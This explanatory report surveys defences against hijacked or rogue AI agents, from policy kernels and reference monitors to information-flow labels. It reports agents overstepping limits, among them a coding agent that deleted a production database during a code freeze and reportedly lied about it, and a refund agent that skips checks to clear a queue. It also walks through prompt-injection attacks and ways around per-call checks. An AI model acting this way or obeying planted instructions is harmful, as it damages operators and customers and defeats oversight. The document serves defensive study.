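# Containing Rogue or Compromised AI Agents: Policy Kernels, Behavioural Baselines, Quarantine and Circuit Breakers

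## AI agents, how they go wrong, and the four parts of containment

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, sending mail or changing records. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work, all of which require real access to the systems involved. That access makes an agent dangerous if an attacker steers it or if it departs from its task on its own. Containment means limiting the damage in both cases. Unlike training a model to behave well, containment matters only once the model has chosen a harmful action.

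### From a message to an effect

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model, including the software that passes input to the model, carries out its requests and returns the results. By itself, the model only produces text. Tools are part of the harness under this definition, but they deserve separate attention because they let the model's text affect the world.

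Take a hypothetical agent at an online shop, the refund agent. It reads customer mail, looks up orders, issues refunds under $500 and sends replies. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps that follow in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the refund agent would work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's mail.
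2. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates text in response.
3. That text is either a final message or a tool call, meaning a structured request for the harness to do something, such as "look up this order".
4. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats, here through a refund of $38 and a reply to the customer, until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. That ends the turn.

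A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, and the closing message is often the least important output. Codex's main output, for example, is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine. The shop's agent has already refunded the customer by the time anyone reads its message saying so.

Everything the model has seen during the turn sits in one growing prompt. Codex tags items with roles that rank how much weight the model should give them, but this ranking only guides the model and is not enforced. The shop's instructions and a stranger's mail both arrive as text, which makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows instructions planted in content the agent reads.

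A good deal of containment happens between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a harness may do at that point: check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the call's arguments or ask a person for approval. None of these checks is automatic. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach) covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent with a shell can also write and run a script, in which case the harness receives one command, however many actions the script performs. It is therefore more useful to plan containment around action paths than tool calls. An action path is any route by which an agent's decision takes effect, whether a declared tool call, a script it wrote or a direct network connection.

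### Compromised agents and rogue agents

In case A, an email in the refund agent's inbox contains white text on a white background, which a human reader would miss. The text is an instruction to export the customer table and send it to an outside address, and the model follows it. The agent is now compromised, meaning that it acts for an attacker.

Case B has no attacker. A manager tells the agent to clear the queue before the weekend. A refund closes a complaint, and looking up the order first adds a step, so the agent issues refunds without checking orders. This is a rogue agent, meaning one that takes significant harmful or unauthorised actions that nobody instructed. Every refund stays under the $500 limit, but two hundred refunds of $499 cost the shop $99,800.

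Both cases have real counterparts, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens with one of each. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry classifies EchoLeak as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer, and the deletion as realised harm.

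Of the 487 public records in their registry, 110 describe attacks or attempts in the wild and 92 describe failures with no adversary. Real harm followed in 87 of those 92. These counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Some of the failures involve physical machines, and not every attack hijacked an agent. The authors' employer also sells agent-security products. Even so, the registry makes it hard to dismiss case B, and common tests can miss it entirely. InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases, plants an attacker's instruction in every one, so an agent could pass them all and still cause losses when nobody is attacking it.

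Security organisations draw the line between the two kinds of agent in different places. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the main security risks in software, released a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gave EchoLeak as the example of "Agent Goal Hijack", the first entry, and Replit as the example of "Rogue Agents", the tenth. These examples match cases A and B, but the tenth entry is wider than its example. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and gives repeated injections and compromised components as causes alongside gradual drift in behaviour. Snyk's training lesson on the category, *Rogue agents*, explains that the concern is the loss of reliable behaviour once an agent has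 begun to diverge, whatever the cause. On this reading, case A is a goal hijack when the mail arrives and becomes a rogue-agent problem if the agent goes on serving the attacker. Case B is a rogue-agent problem throughout.

In October 2026 three US agencies chose a different test, based on who gave the instruction. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency define an "SI control incident" in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has explicitly or implicitly imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source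 directed the action. In a footnote, the agencies count actions resulting from a prompt injection, or from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, as instructed.

Case A therefore falls outside the definition. Case B probably falls inside it, since the agencies name unauthorised financial transactions among their examples and "check the order before refunding" is at least an implicit policy. But the word "significant" is open to interpretation. One unchecked refund of $30 would hardly qualify, and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work.

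TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls the definition's exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot, arguing that the event is an intrusion for the company whose systems an agent breaks into. The article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these actions reached an outside party, such as the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. But the events took place during training and evaluation, and many seem to be the uninstructed kind that the definition does cover. They better support the article's other complaint, that the agencies wrote mainly for developers and not for the companies that agents hit. Leaving out hijacked agents makes sense for a developer who wants to learn what a model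 does unprompted. NIST may end up with guidance for both. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

A barrier can work without any of these definitions. A rule that allows a refund only after the agent has looked up a matching order would stop case B, and it would also stop a fraudster who hid a refund request in an email. A ban on sending customer records to outside addresses applies whether the request began with a planted instruction or with the agent misreading its task. The barrier has to detect the harmful effect, and knowing the cause would add little.

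An investigator does need to know the cause, because the repair depends on it. In case A, somebody has to find the mail, work out which other agents read it and establish what data left the company. In case B, the fault lies in the instruction, the model or the missing check, and every other agent with the same set-up may well do the same thing. The National Law Review reports that the agencies want investigators to preserve even rejected tool calls and to examine similar agents, presumably for this reason.

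The evidence is also easily lost. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed how an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so a rerun may not reproduce the incident. Snyk warns that without the agent's saved state an organisation cannot tell drift from compromise. Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute for this evidence. Sotiropoulos cites the Replit chief executive's statement that the agent "hid it and lied about it" after the deletion.

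### The four parts

A policy kernel is a small trusted component that checks every action against policy and enforces the decision. For the refund agent, it would hold rules such as the order check. It would sit outside the model, so text in a customer's mail could not rewrite it. It is different from an operating-system kernel, which is the core of a system such as Linux.

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of what one agent normally does, and monitoring software uses it to flag departures. The refund agent's baseline might record that the agent looks up an order before nearly every refund and replies only to the person who wrote in.

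A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that restricts or stops an agent when a count, rate or budget passes a limit. For example, it might trip after twenty refunds in an hour or $2,000 in refunds in a day. The rule applies whether or not any particular refund was right.

Quarantine cuts one agent off from its model, credentials, network and other agents while preserving the evidence. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that shutting down the machine an agent runs on may not be enough, because the agent can reach many connected services.

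OWASP recommends some version of all four. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a vendor's restatement of OWASP's list, includes behavioural baselines, circuit breakers and an external policy engine that validates an agent's plans before they run. Velida, in *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, quotes OWASP's advice to revoke a rogue agent's credentials and quarantine it in a sandbox for forensic review. The need for automatic limits is older than language models. Snyk gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 through trades that were all valid and authorised, after a faulty software deployment left old code running on one server.

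The parts can also trigger or adjust one another. Suppose the monitoring software in case B finds that the agent looked up the order for only 12 of its last 40 refunds, compared with a baseline of 39. Its alarm can make the policy kernel stricter, so that any refund above $50 needs a person's approval, and cut the circuit breaker's limit from twenty refunds an hour to five. A sixth refund within an hour then trips the breaker, which stops the agent and sends it into quarantine. The 28 refunds made without a look-up have already gone out, but stopping the agent prevents more.

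The signal can run the other way in case A. The policy kernel refuses the export, and the agent, still following the planted text, tries to paste customer records into a reply instead. A circuit breaker that counts refusals can trip on the third attempt. Once investigators find the mail, the operator can bar every other agent that read it from sending attachments.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists adjusting an agent's autonomy in this way among OWASP's mitigations, along with a failure that would defeat it. In what OWASP calls Workflow Authorization Drift, a purchasing agent gets approval for a purchase, someone then lowers the user's spending limit, and the purchase goes ahead on the old approval. A tighter limit takes effect only if the policy kernel checks again at each action.

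Linking the parts also lets a mistake in one spread to the others. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. The defence agents downstream accept the alert, escalate automatically and shut down services although there is no threat. A shop that lets a single baseline alarm freeze its refunds runs the same risk whenever a product recall changes what customers write about.

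### Which part should carry the weight

Advocates of the policy kernel would rely mainly on written rules, because an action that never runs does no harm, whatever led the model to request it. Others think checking one action at a time is not enough, since whether an email may go out can depend on what the agent read before writing it. Those who favour baselines argue that nobody can write every rule in advance, and that comparing an agent's behaviour with a record of its normal work can expose harm the rules allow. Another group assumes that some harmful action will get through and concentrates on stopping the agent fast and limiting what it can reach in the meantime. Others would rely less on these controls and more on steering the model as it works, training it to resist attack and giving it narrower access from the start.

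## The case for checking every action against written rules

The shop could tell the refund agent in its standing instructions never to send customer records outside the company. A planted instruction could override that rule, because both reach the model as text. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Control Specification* (2026) gives this as the reason such prompts are useful but unenforceable. Training the model to refuse has a similar weakness. Uchibeke (2026) argues in *Before the Tool Call* that training changes how often a model misbehaves but cannot guarantee any single output.

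Advocates of a policy kernel want a guarantee that does not depend on the model. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues that agents are useful because they can handle cases nobody planned for, but that this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee what they will decide. Brooker would therefore put a deterministic layer outside the agent, one that always gives the same decision for the same inputs, to limit which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. AWS sells such a layer, but the argument applies to any version of it.

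Suppose the layer permits one refund per order, up to the price the customer paid. The shop can then work out the most it could lose through refunds without predicting the next attack. If it has $300,000 of orders that it has not yet refunded, the limit is $300,000. That limit is high, and lowering it takes more rules, such as a 30-day limit on returns, but no email can raise it, however cleverly written.

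Tests of such layers have gone as the argument predicts. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a model connected to a gateway tried to escalate to a shell, read secrets, send data out through a web request and delete the audit log, and the gateway blocked all four attempts. Uchibeke ran a larger test with a $5,000 bounty and 1,151 attack sessions. Under a permissive policy, attackers succeeded in manipulating the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke's company makes the system. The zero is roughly what the design should produce, since an attacker who persuades the model still can't make it carry out an action the rules forbid. The 74.6% may be more informative, because it shows how little the model's own judgement would have protected the operator.

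### The reference monitor

The idea is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run arbitrary programs. An agent with valid credentials and a shell is in much the same position.

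The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter the check can defeat it.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
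3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The panel used a Honeywell operating system of the time, GCOS III, to show how a design can fail. Most of that system ran with its memory checks suspended, which broke the second requirement. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The same problem arises if a company treats its whole agent harness as the security mechanism, which is the main reason for keeping a policy kernel small.

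Anderson also thought attack tests were poor proof of security. Testers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security remains unknown. By that standard, 879 failed attempts are weaker evidence than a good argument that there is no way around the check.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned similar ideas into general design principles. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. For an agent, this means checking every action before it takes effect, including actions inside scripts the agent wrote. Their principle of fail-safe defaults denies access unless it is explicitly permitted.

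Modern systems usually divide the checking between two components, which NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, calls the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The enforcement point intercepts a request, the decision point evaluates it against the rules, and the enforcement point then carries out the decision. The shop could have one enforcement point in front of its refund system and another in front of its mail server, both using the same decision point, so its security staff would maintain a single set of rules.

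NIST also explains why the enforcement point should sit close to whatever it protects. It compares the space behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same screening and moves about freely. An agent checked only at login can move just as freely behind the checkpoint.

### One tool call, step by step

Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, shows how these parts fit together. Suppose the refund agent wants to refund $38 for the broken lamp.

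1. Interception. The model produces a tool call for the refund. Before running it, the harness calls a hook, which is code that runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop, and waits for an answer.
2. Identity. The system reads the agent's passport, a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. It verifies the signature on every call.
3. Structured input. The decision point receives named fields, not a conversation. For refunds, Uchibeke's rules require an amount, a currency and a reason code.
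4. Rule evaluation. The system checks that the passport is active, that refunds are among the agent's capabilities, that a policy for refunds exists and that the agent's identity has been verified to the level the policy requires. It then tests the call against each rule, for example whether $38 exceeds the limit per transaction. These are simple comparisons, and no model takes part.
5. Verdict. The result is allow, deny or escalate, which means passing the decision to a person. Uchibeke's reference software does not implement escalation yet.
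6. Enforcement. The harness issues the refund only if the verdict is allow. A denial comes back with a reason, so the agent can tell the customer that the amount was too high instead of reporting a vague error.
7. Log entry. The system signs a record of the agent, the tool, the parameters, the decision and the time.

The first step depends on a large assumption, that the harness calls the hook every time, which Uchibeke lists among the system's trust assumptions. The fourth step has a smaller problem with daily limits. Uchibeke's sample passport caps payments at $5,000 each and $25,000 a day, but the published algorithm compares one call with fixed limits. The daily cap therefore works only if another component keeps the running total and supplies it with the call.

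### Default deny and fail closed

A rule writer has to decide what happens to an action that no rule covers. Under default deny, the system refuses it. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes a plug-in that works this way. The plug-in first applies the rules that deny a call, then any that send guidance back to the model, and then those that allow the call. It refuses any call that matches none of them.

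Suppose the shop's developers add a bulk-export tool and forget to tell the security staff. A policy that lists forbidden actions lets the refund agent use the new tool at once, while a policy that lists permitted actions blocks it until somebody writes a rule for it. The delay is irritating but safe. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes how easy this is to get wrong. Its gate sorts an agent's shell commands into classes of risk, and an earlier version left any command that matched no pattern unclassified. The fix was to place unmatched commands in a general class for shell commands.

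Failing closed means that if the decision point crashes or does not answer, actions stop instead of passing unchecked. In that case, the Open Agent Passport refuses calls unless an operator has explicitly chosen otherwise. Uchibeke allows this exception for development work and records it in the log.

Both policies trade availability for safety. An attacker who cannot get past a policy kernel that fails closed may still be able to overload it, which would stop the shop's refunds until somebody restored the kernel. That risk seems reasonable for a refund agent, but it would be harder to accept for an agent that keeps a hospital's systems running.

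### Rules for the refund agent

Two languages are common for writing such rules. Cedar is the one AWS uses in Brooker's example, a rule that allows a refund agent to issue refunds below $500. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. In Cedar, a policy for the shop might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"look_up_order",
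  resource
);

permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.order.found &&
  context.amount < 500 &&
  context.amount <= context.order.price_paid &&
  !context.order.refunded
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"send_mail",
  resource
)
when { context.recipient == context.ticket.sender };

forbid (
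  principal,
  action == Action::"send_mail",
  resource
)
when { context.attachments > 0 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the context holds facts about that request. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule.

The harness has to get the facts about the order from the shop's database. If the model supplied them, a hijacked or error-prone model could mark a nonexistent order as found, and the rule would offer no protection.

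In case B, the refund rule compares each request with the order record, so a refund without a matching order fails even if the agent never checked the record. Two hundred refunds of $499 go through only if the shop has two hundred unrefunded orders worth at least $499 each. The rule cannot verify that a customer's lamp was broken, so an agent in a hurry could still refund genuine orders because of baseless complaints.

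In case A, the export of the customer table fails because no rule permits it. An email to the outside address fails because the recipient is not the person who wrote in, and attaching the table would be a second reason to block it. The rules stop both actions even if their author never foresaw an attack hidden in white text on a white background.

### Microsoft's specification and OWASP's standard

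Policy languages such as Cedar and Rego can evaluate a request, but they don't model an agent's loop. A developer still has to decide when to check, what information to collect and how to carry out the verdict. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, introduced in June 2026, covers these steps. It is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package that also includes circuit breakers and a kill switch.

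The specification defines eight interception points. The right-hand column gives checks that the shop might make at each.

| Interception point | What the policy can examine | Possible check at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent start-up | Configuration and environment | Refuse to start if the list of tools has changed |
| Input | The user's message, before the model sees it | Flag hidden text in a customer's mail |
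| Before a model call | Everything about to go to the model | Remove card numbers |
| After a model call | The model's response, before the harness acts on it | Flag a request for an unknown tool |
| Before a tool call | Tool name and arguments | Apply the refund rule |
| After a tool call | The tool's result, before the model sees it | Remove other customers' addresses |
| Output | The final reply | Redact personal data |
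| Agent shutdown | The session as a whole | Confirm that every refund has a log entry |

At each point the harness supplies a structured input. It names the interception point and the policy target, which is the item under evaluation, such as a tool's arguments. A snapshot holds the wider context, including the user's role, earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data. Annotations carry results from classifiers or from other models acting as judges, and a last field describes the tool and its clearance. A Rego version of the shop's mail rule could use these fields directly:

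```
package refund_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.tool.name == "send_mail"
  input.policy_target.value.to == input.snapshot.ticket.sender
}
```

The possible verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate. The version inside the toolkit adds a fifth, transform, which replaces the original content with an altered version, such as a reply with the card number blanked out. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the toolkit's code documentation, describes the harness as the enforcement point and Microsoft's software as the decision point.

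That software keeps no memory between calls, so its verdicts are easy to reproduce, but its rules cannot take an earlier tool call into account unless the harness includes it in the snapshot. Microsoft promises the same verdict for the same snapshot and the same annotator results. However, a model acting as a judge may give different results for the same snapshot, and the verdict of any rule that relies on it may then change too.

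OWASP's Agent Control Standard shares the abbreviation ACS with Microsoft's specification. The OWASP standard's contributors published version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, six days before Microsoft's article, and according to *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it now belongs to OWASP's generative-AI security project. Fogel (2026) describes it in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, written on behalf of Pillar Security, a founding contributor. The standard defines hooks that any agent platform can offer, so that a separate "Guardian Agent" can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer an action. It also covers a common log format and a live inventory of the agent's components. Each security vendor decides how its guardian reaches a verdict, and nothing in Fogel's description requires written rules. Microsoft's specification is closer to a policy kernel because it includes the software that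 evaluates the rules.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Most current tools run inside the agent's own process. That troubles Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, because an agent that can execute code there might replace the function that checks it. They propose four properties for a control that the agent cannot escape:

1. The control runs in a separate process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
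2. The control checks every consequential action before it takes effect, and it sits on the only path from the agent to that action.
3. If the control fails, the system refuses the action. If the agent cannot reach the control at start-up, the agent does not start.
4. Every allowed action leaves a signed entry in a log that outsiders can verify, using a key that the control itself does not hold.

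The first two correspond closely to Anderson's requirements that the monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. To meet the second, Dobrin and Chmiel place four enforcement points in a row, from the web server down to the individual tool, and any of them can block an action. Their build process rejects a deployment that lacks one. Brooker meets the same requirement by having the agent's environment block all network traffic except to the gateway, so a script the agent writes cannot bypass it.

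Microsoft's toolkit, by contrast, relies on the agent's framework to call it, which Dobrin and Chmiel regard as its main structural weakness. A third-party overview, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, confirms that the toolkit works in the Python software around the agent, not in the operating-system kernel. It adds that Microsoft's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers.

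Dobrin and Chmiel also offer a machine-checked proof that their kernel fails closed. Unlike ordinary tests, which cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, a proof covers every input. They used Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to show that in an abstract model, the gate lets a call through under the fail-closed configuration only if the kernel returned "allow" and no transmission error occurred. They then used Kani, which checks code in the Rust programming language, to examine a function in the production software.

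That function is very small and decides whether the client software may contact the kernel after recent failures. Dobrin and Chmiel call this mechanism a circuit breaker, although it monitors the kernel's health, not the agent's conduct. The function takes three inputs: whether the breaker is closed, open or half-open, whether a waiting period has passed, and whether a trial request is already under way. These give 12 possible combinations, and the software also includes an ordinary test that covers them all. The proof is genuine and applies to the shipped code, so the two cannot diverge, but it establishes much less than "machine-checked safety kernel" might suggest.

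Dobrin and Chmiel's proof does not cover the code that evaluates policies, the code that signs and verifies authorisations or the structure of the log, all of which they only tested. The proof also assumes that the client knows whether the kernel is reachable, which they have yet to confirm under heavy load. A proof about failing closed also cannot show that the shop wrote the right rules.

Their experience suggests these gaps matter. When they moved the kernel from Python to Rust, 1,000 test requests produced identical output in both versions. But the first daily comparison against the live system found nine differences, some of them in the decisions themselves.

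They also tested the kernel against an adversary in a replica of their company's production system. The system tried to modify itself 1,000 times, and the kernel refused all 704 attempts that targeted its safety-critical core and permitted the other 296, which were harmless. The setting was unusual because the kernel controlled what they call a deterministic world model, not an agent built on a language model. No outside team had yet attacked a live deployment.

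### Delay per decision

Checking every action is practical only if each check is quick. Developers have published widely varying times, partly because they measured different things. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a time for evaluating rules beside the agent, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports one for Microsoft's toolkit.

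| Source | What the figure covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Five-plane architecture | One decision, beside the agent | Under 0.01 ms |
| aiAuthZ | One decision at a gateway, with two database writes | 0.006 to 0.030 ms |
| Help Net Security | 99th percentile for Microsoft's policy engine | Under 0.1 ms |
| Uchibeke | Median decision | 53 ms |
| Taneja and Weber | Median for the whole hook | 67.6 ms |
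| Dobrin and Chmiel | 99th percentile with 20 requests at once | 497 ms |

Evaluating the rules takes almost no time. Nearly all of Taneja and Weber's 67.6 milliseconds is spent starting a new process for each check, and *aiAuthZ* attributes a 53-millisecond delay in a rival system to a cloud registry lookup. Dobrin and Chmiel's figure comes from comparing their Python and Rust versions, and the Rust version met a 10-millisecond limit on the production host.

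Each agent action typically takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, according to the five-plane architecture. A session with 300 tool calls would spend about 20 seconds on checks at Taneja and Weber's speed and 9 milliseconds at the slowest speed in *aiAuthZ*. Neither delay seems a serious obstacle, though the five-plane architecture identifies one real source of overhead, classifying individual data records by sensitivity.

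Trying to save those seconds may be riskier than accepting the delay. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit systems that skip checks on low-stakes calls, reuse old decisions without rechecking the context or check calls in batches. If the shop reused its approval for the lamp, for example, the agent could refund the same $38 twice. The survey also discusses sending familiar calls through a fast route and giving only unusual ones a full evaluation. But some component then has to sort the calls, and an attacker could flood the slow route by making the agent produce many borderline requests.

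### Where single-call rules run out

The shop's mail rule permits replies to the person who wrote in, and in case A that person is the attacker. If the hidden text asks the agent to paste fifty customers' records into its reply, the rule allows it because the reply goes to a permitted recipient and has no attachment.

The shop could fix this by letting the agent look up only the orders of the customer who wrote, so it would have nothing to leak. An office assistant can't be restricted this way because its job is to read widely. In Microsoft's example, an agent with access to the chat service Slack can harmlessly post a meeting summary there, but the same access becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Microsoft acknowledges that traditional access control can establish whether a credential may use a resource, but says it cannot express whether a call is still safe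 given everything the agent has accessed.

Taneja and Weber found the same limit in shell commands. An agent can download a file, make it executable and run it in three separate steps, none of which looks like running code straight from the internet. Their gate missed all three test cases of this kind. They do not expect better patterns to help, because the harm exists only in the sequence. Microsoft's specification allows the snapshot to include an agent's history, but the harness has to collect that history and mark which data is sensitive, and a rule written only for the current call won't use that history.

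## The case for judging an action by what came before it

Suppose the shop also has the refund agent email a report on the week's refunds to an outside accountant every Friday, and the policy kernel has a rule that permits mail to the accountant's address. The rule works if the report holds weekly totals, but fails if the agent has copied the customer table into the same file. The tool, recipient and file name are the same in both cases, and only the file's history differs.

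Sometimes the history is not enough either, because whether an action is harmful depends on what happens next. For example, an agent setting up a software project may follow an online guide and install a small script that runs at every save. The script may tidy the code or send out passwords, and the installation command looks much the same either way.

People who make this case still want a policy kernel outside the model. They want it to record what the agent has read and copied, and to be able to delay some actions.

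### What a monitor can enforce

Some monitors watch a program step by step and can only allow each step or stop the program. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor both work this way. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

The argument rests on what the monitor can see. It watches a single run, so the policy has to be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself. It also cannot see the future. If the run so far already breaks the policy, the monitor must stop it, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might halt before taking them. Finally, it has to stop a bad run after a finite number of steps. Written out, if a run σ breaks the policy P, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ that no continuation τ can repair:

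¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃ σ′ ≼ σ such that ∀ τ ≽ σ′, ¬P(τ)

Here σ′ ≼ σ means that σ is a continuation of σ′.

A safety property can allow or forbid an action depending on what came before it. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where sending is no longer allowed. How well the rule works depends on how it defines sending, and Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden.

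Information flow is harder to monitor. A secret influenced a message if a different secret would have changed the message, but a monitor observes only the run that took place. If the refund agent reads the customer table and then writes "all refunds in order", the monitor cannot determine whether a different table would have led to the same sentence. It has to enforce a stricter policy, such as treating everything written after the read as if it contained the table. Schneider pointed out that a stricter policy can also forbid harmless runs.

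*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) also lets the monitor hold an action back and release it later. Suppose the shop requires a log entry for every refund and forbids entries for refunds that never happened. Each action is then acceptable only with the other. This rule is not a safety property, because a refund without its entry breaks the rule but adding the entry repairs the violation. A monitor that can only allow or stop actions has to refuse the refund. One that can hold the refund waits for the entry and then releases both, much as a database records all of a transaction or none of it.

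Ligatti and colleagues proved that a holding monitor can enforce every safety property that a stopping monitor can, as well as some policies that a stopping monitor can't. These include policies under which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state, as the shop's run does after each completed pair. The proof assumes that a computer can check the policy and that doing nothing satisfies it.

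It also assumes that the monitor can convincingly simulate the result of the held action, which is often impossible. For example, a reply to an email can't arrive until the email is sent, so the monitor can't see how the program uses the reply before deciding whether to send the email.

### Information-flow labels

An information-flow label is a mark, such as "sensitive", that a system attaches to data and carries along when an agent copies or combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) uses two kinds. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Combined data is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people allowed to see every source may see it. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben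 may read a summary of both.

In case A, the email with the hidden text comes from a stranger, so it carries an untrusted label. The policy kernel can refuse any consequential action the agent proposes while that email is in its prompt, without having to detect the planted instruction.

Applied literally, this would stop the refund agent altogether, since it reads strangers' emails all day. FIDES, an agent loop built by Costa and colleagues, avoids much of the problem by storing untrusted results in variables and putting only the variables' names in the model's prompt. If the agent needs a value from one, such as an order number, a second model without any tools extracts it in a fixed format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated office tasks. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks than a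 basic agent loop under enforcement.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the two models more sharply. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that reads only the user's request and writes a short program setting out every step in advance. A second model, without tools, processes untrusted material while the program runs. A planted instruction can change a value, such as the text of a summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.

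The values still need checking, since an attacker could change the recipient of a legitimate email. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags at every tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that each check covers a single moment, while some rules concern the whole run, such as a rule that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Their extension checks the program against such rules before it starts. Schneider's monitor lacks this information because it sees only the steps already taken.

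Labels must also stay attached to data when it passes from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinator pasted a summary of the database into its instructions for the third agent. A sentence planted in the database therefore reached the third agent as a trusted instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Sending untrusted values through a separate channel, with their labels attached, prevented this. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the new channel. The weakness was rarely exploited on average, but an attacker who knew about it could target it deliberately.

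*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), another forerunner, takes account of history by changing the rules during the run. A language model writes a narrow policy from the user's request and proposes changes after each tool result. A logic solver then checks whether the proposed policy permits any call that the old one did not. If it doesn't, the change takes effect at once. If it does, someone has to approve the change, or a setting chosen in advance determines the outcome.

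In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list mentions a summary for Slack, so the policy must widen to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to posts addressed to that name. A later email tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model that writes the policy changes it to allow this, the solver classifies the change as a widening and sends it for approval.

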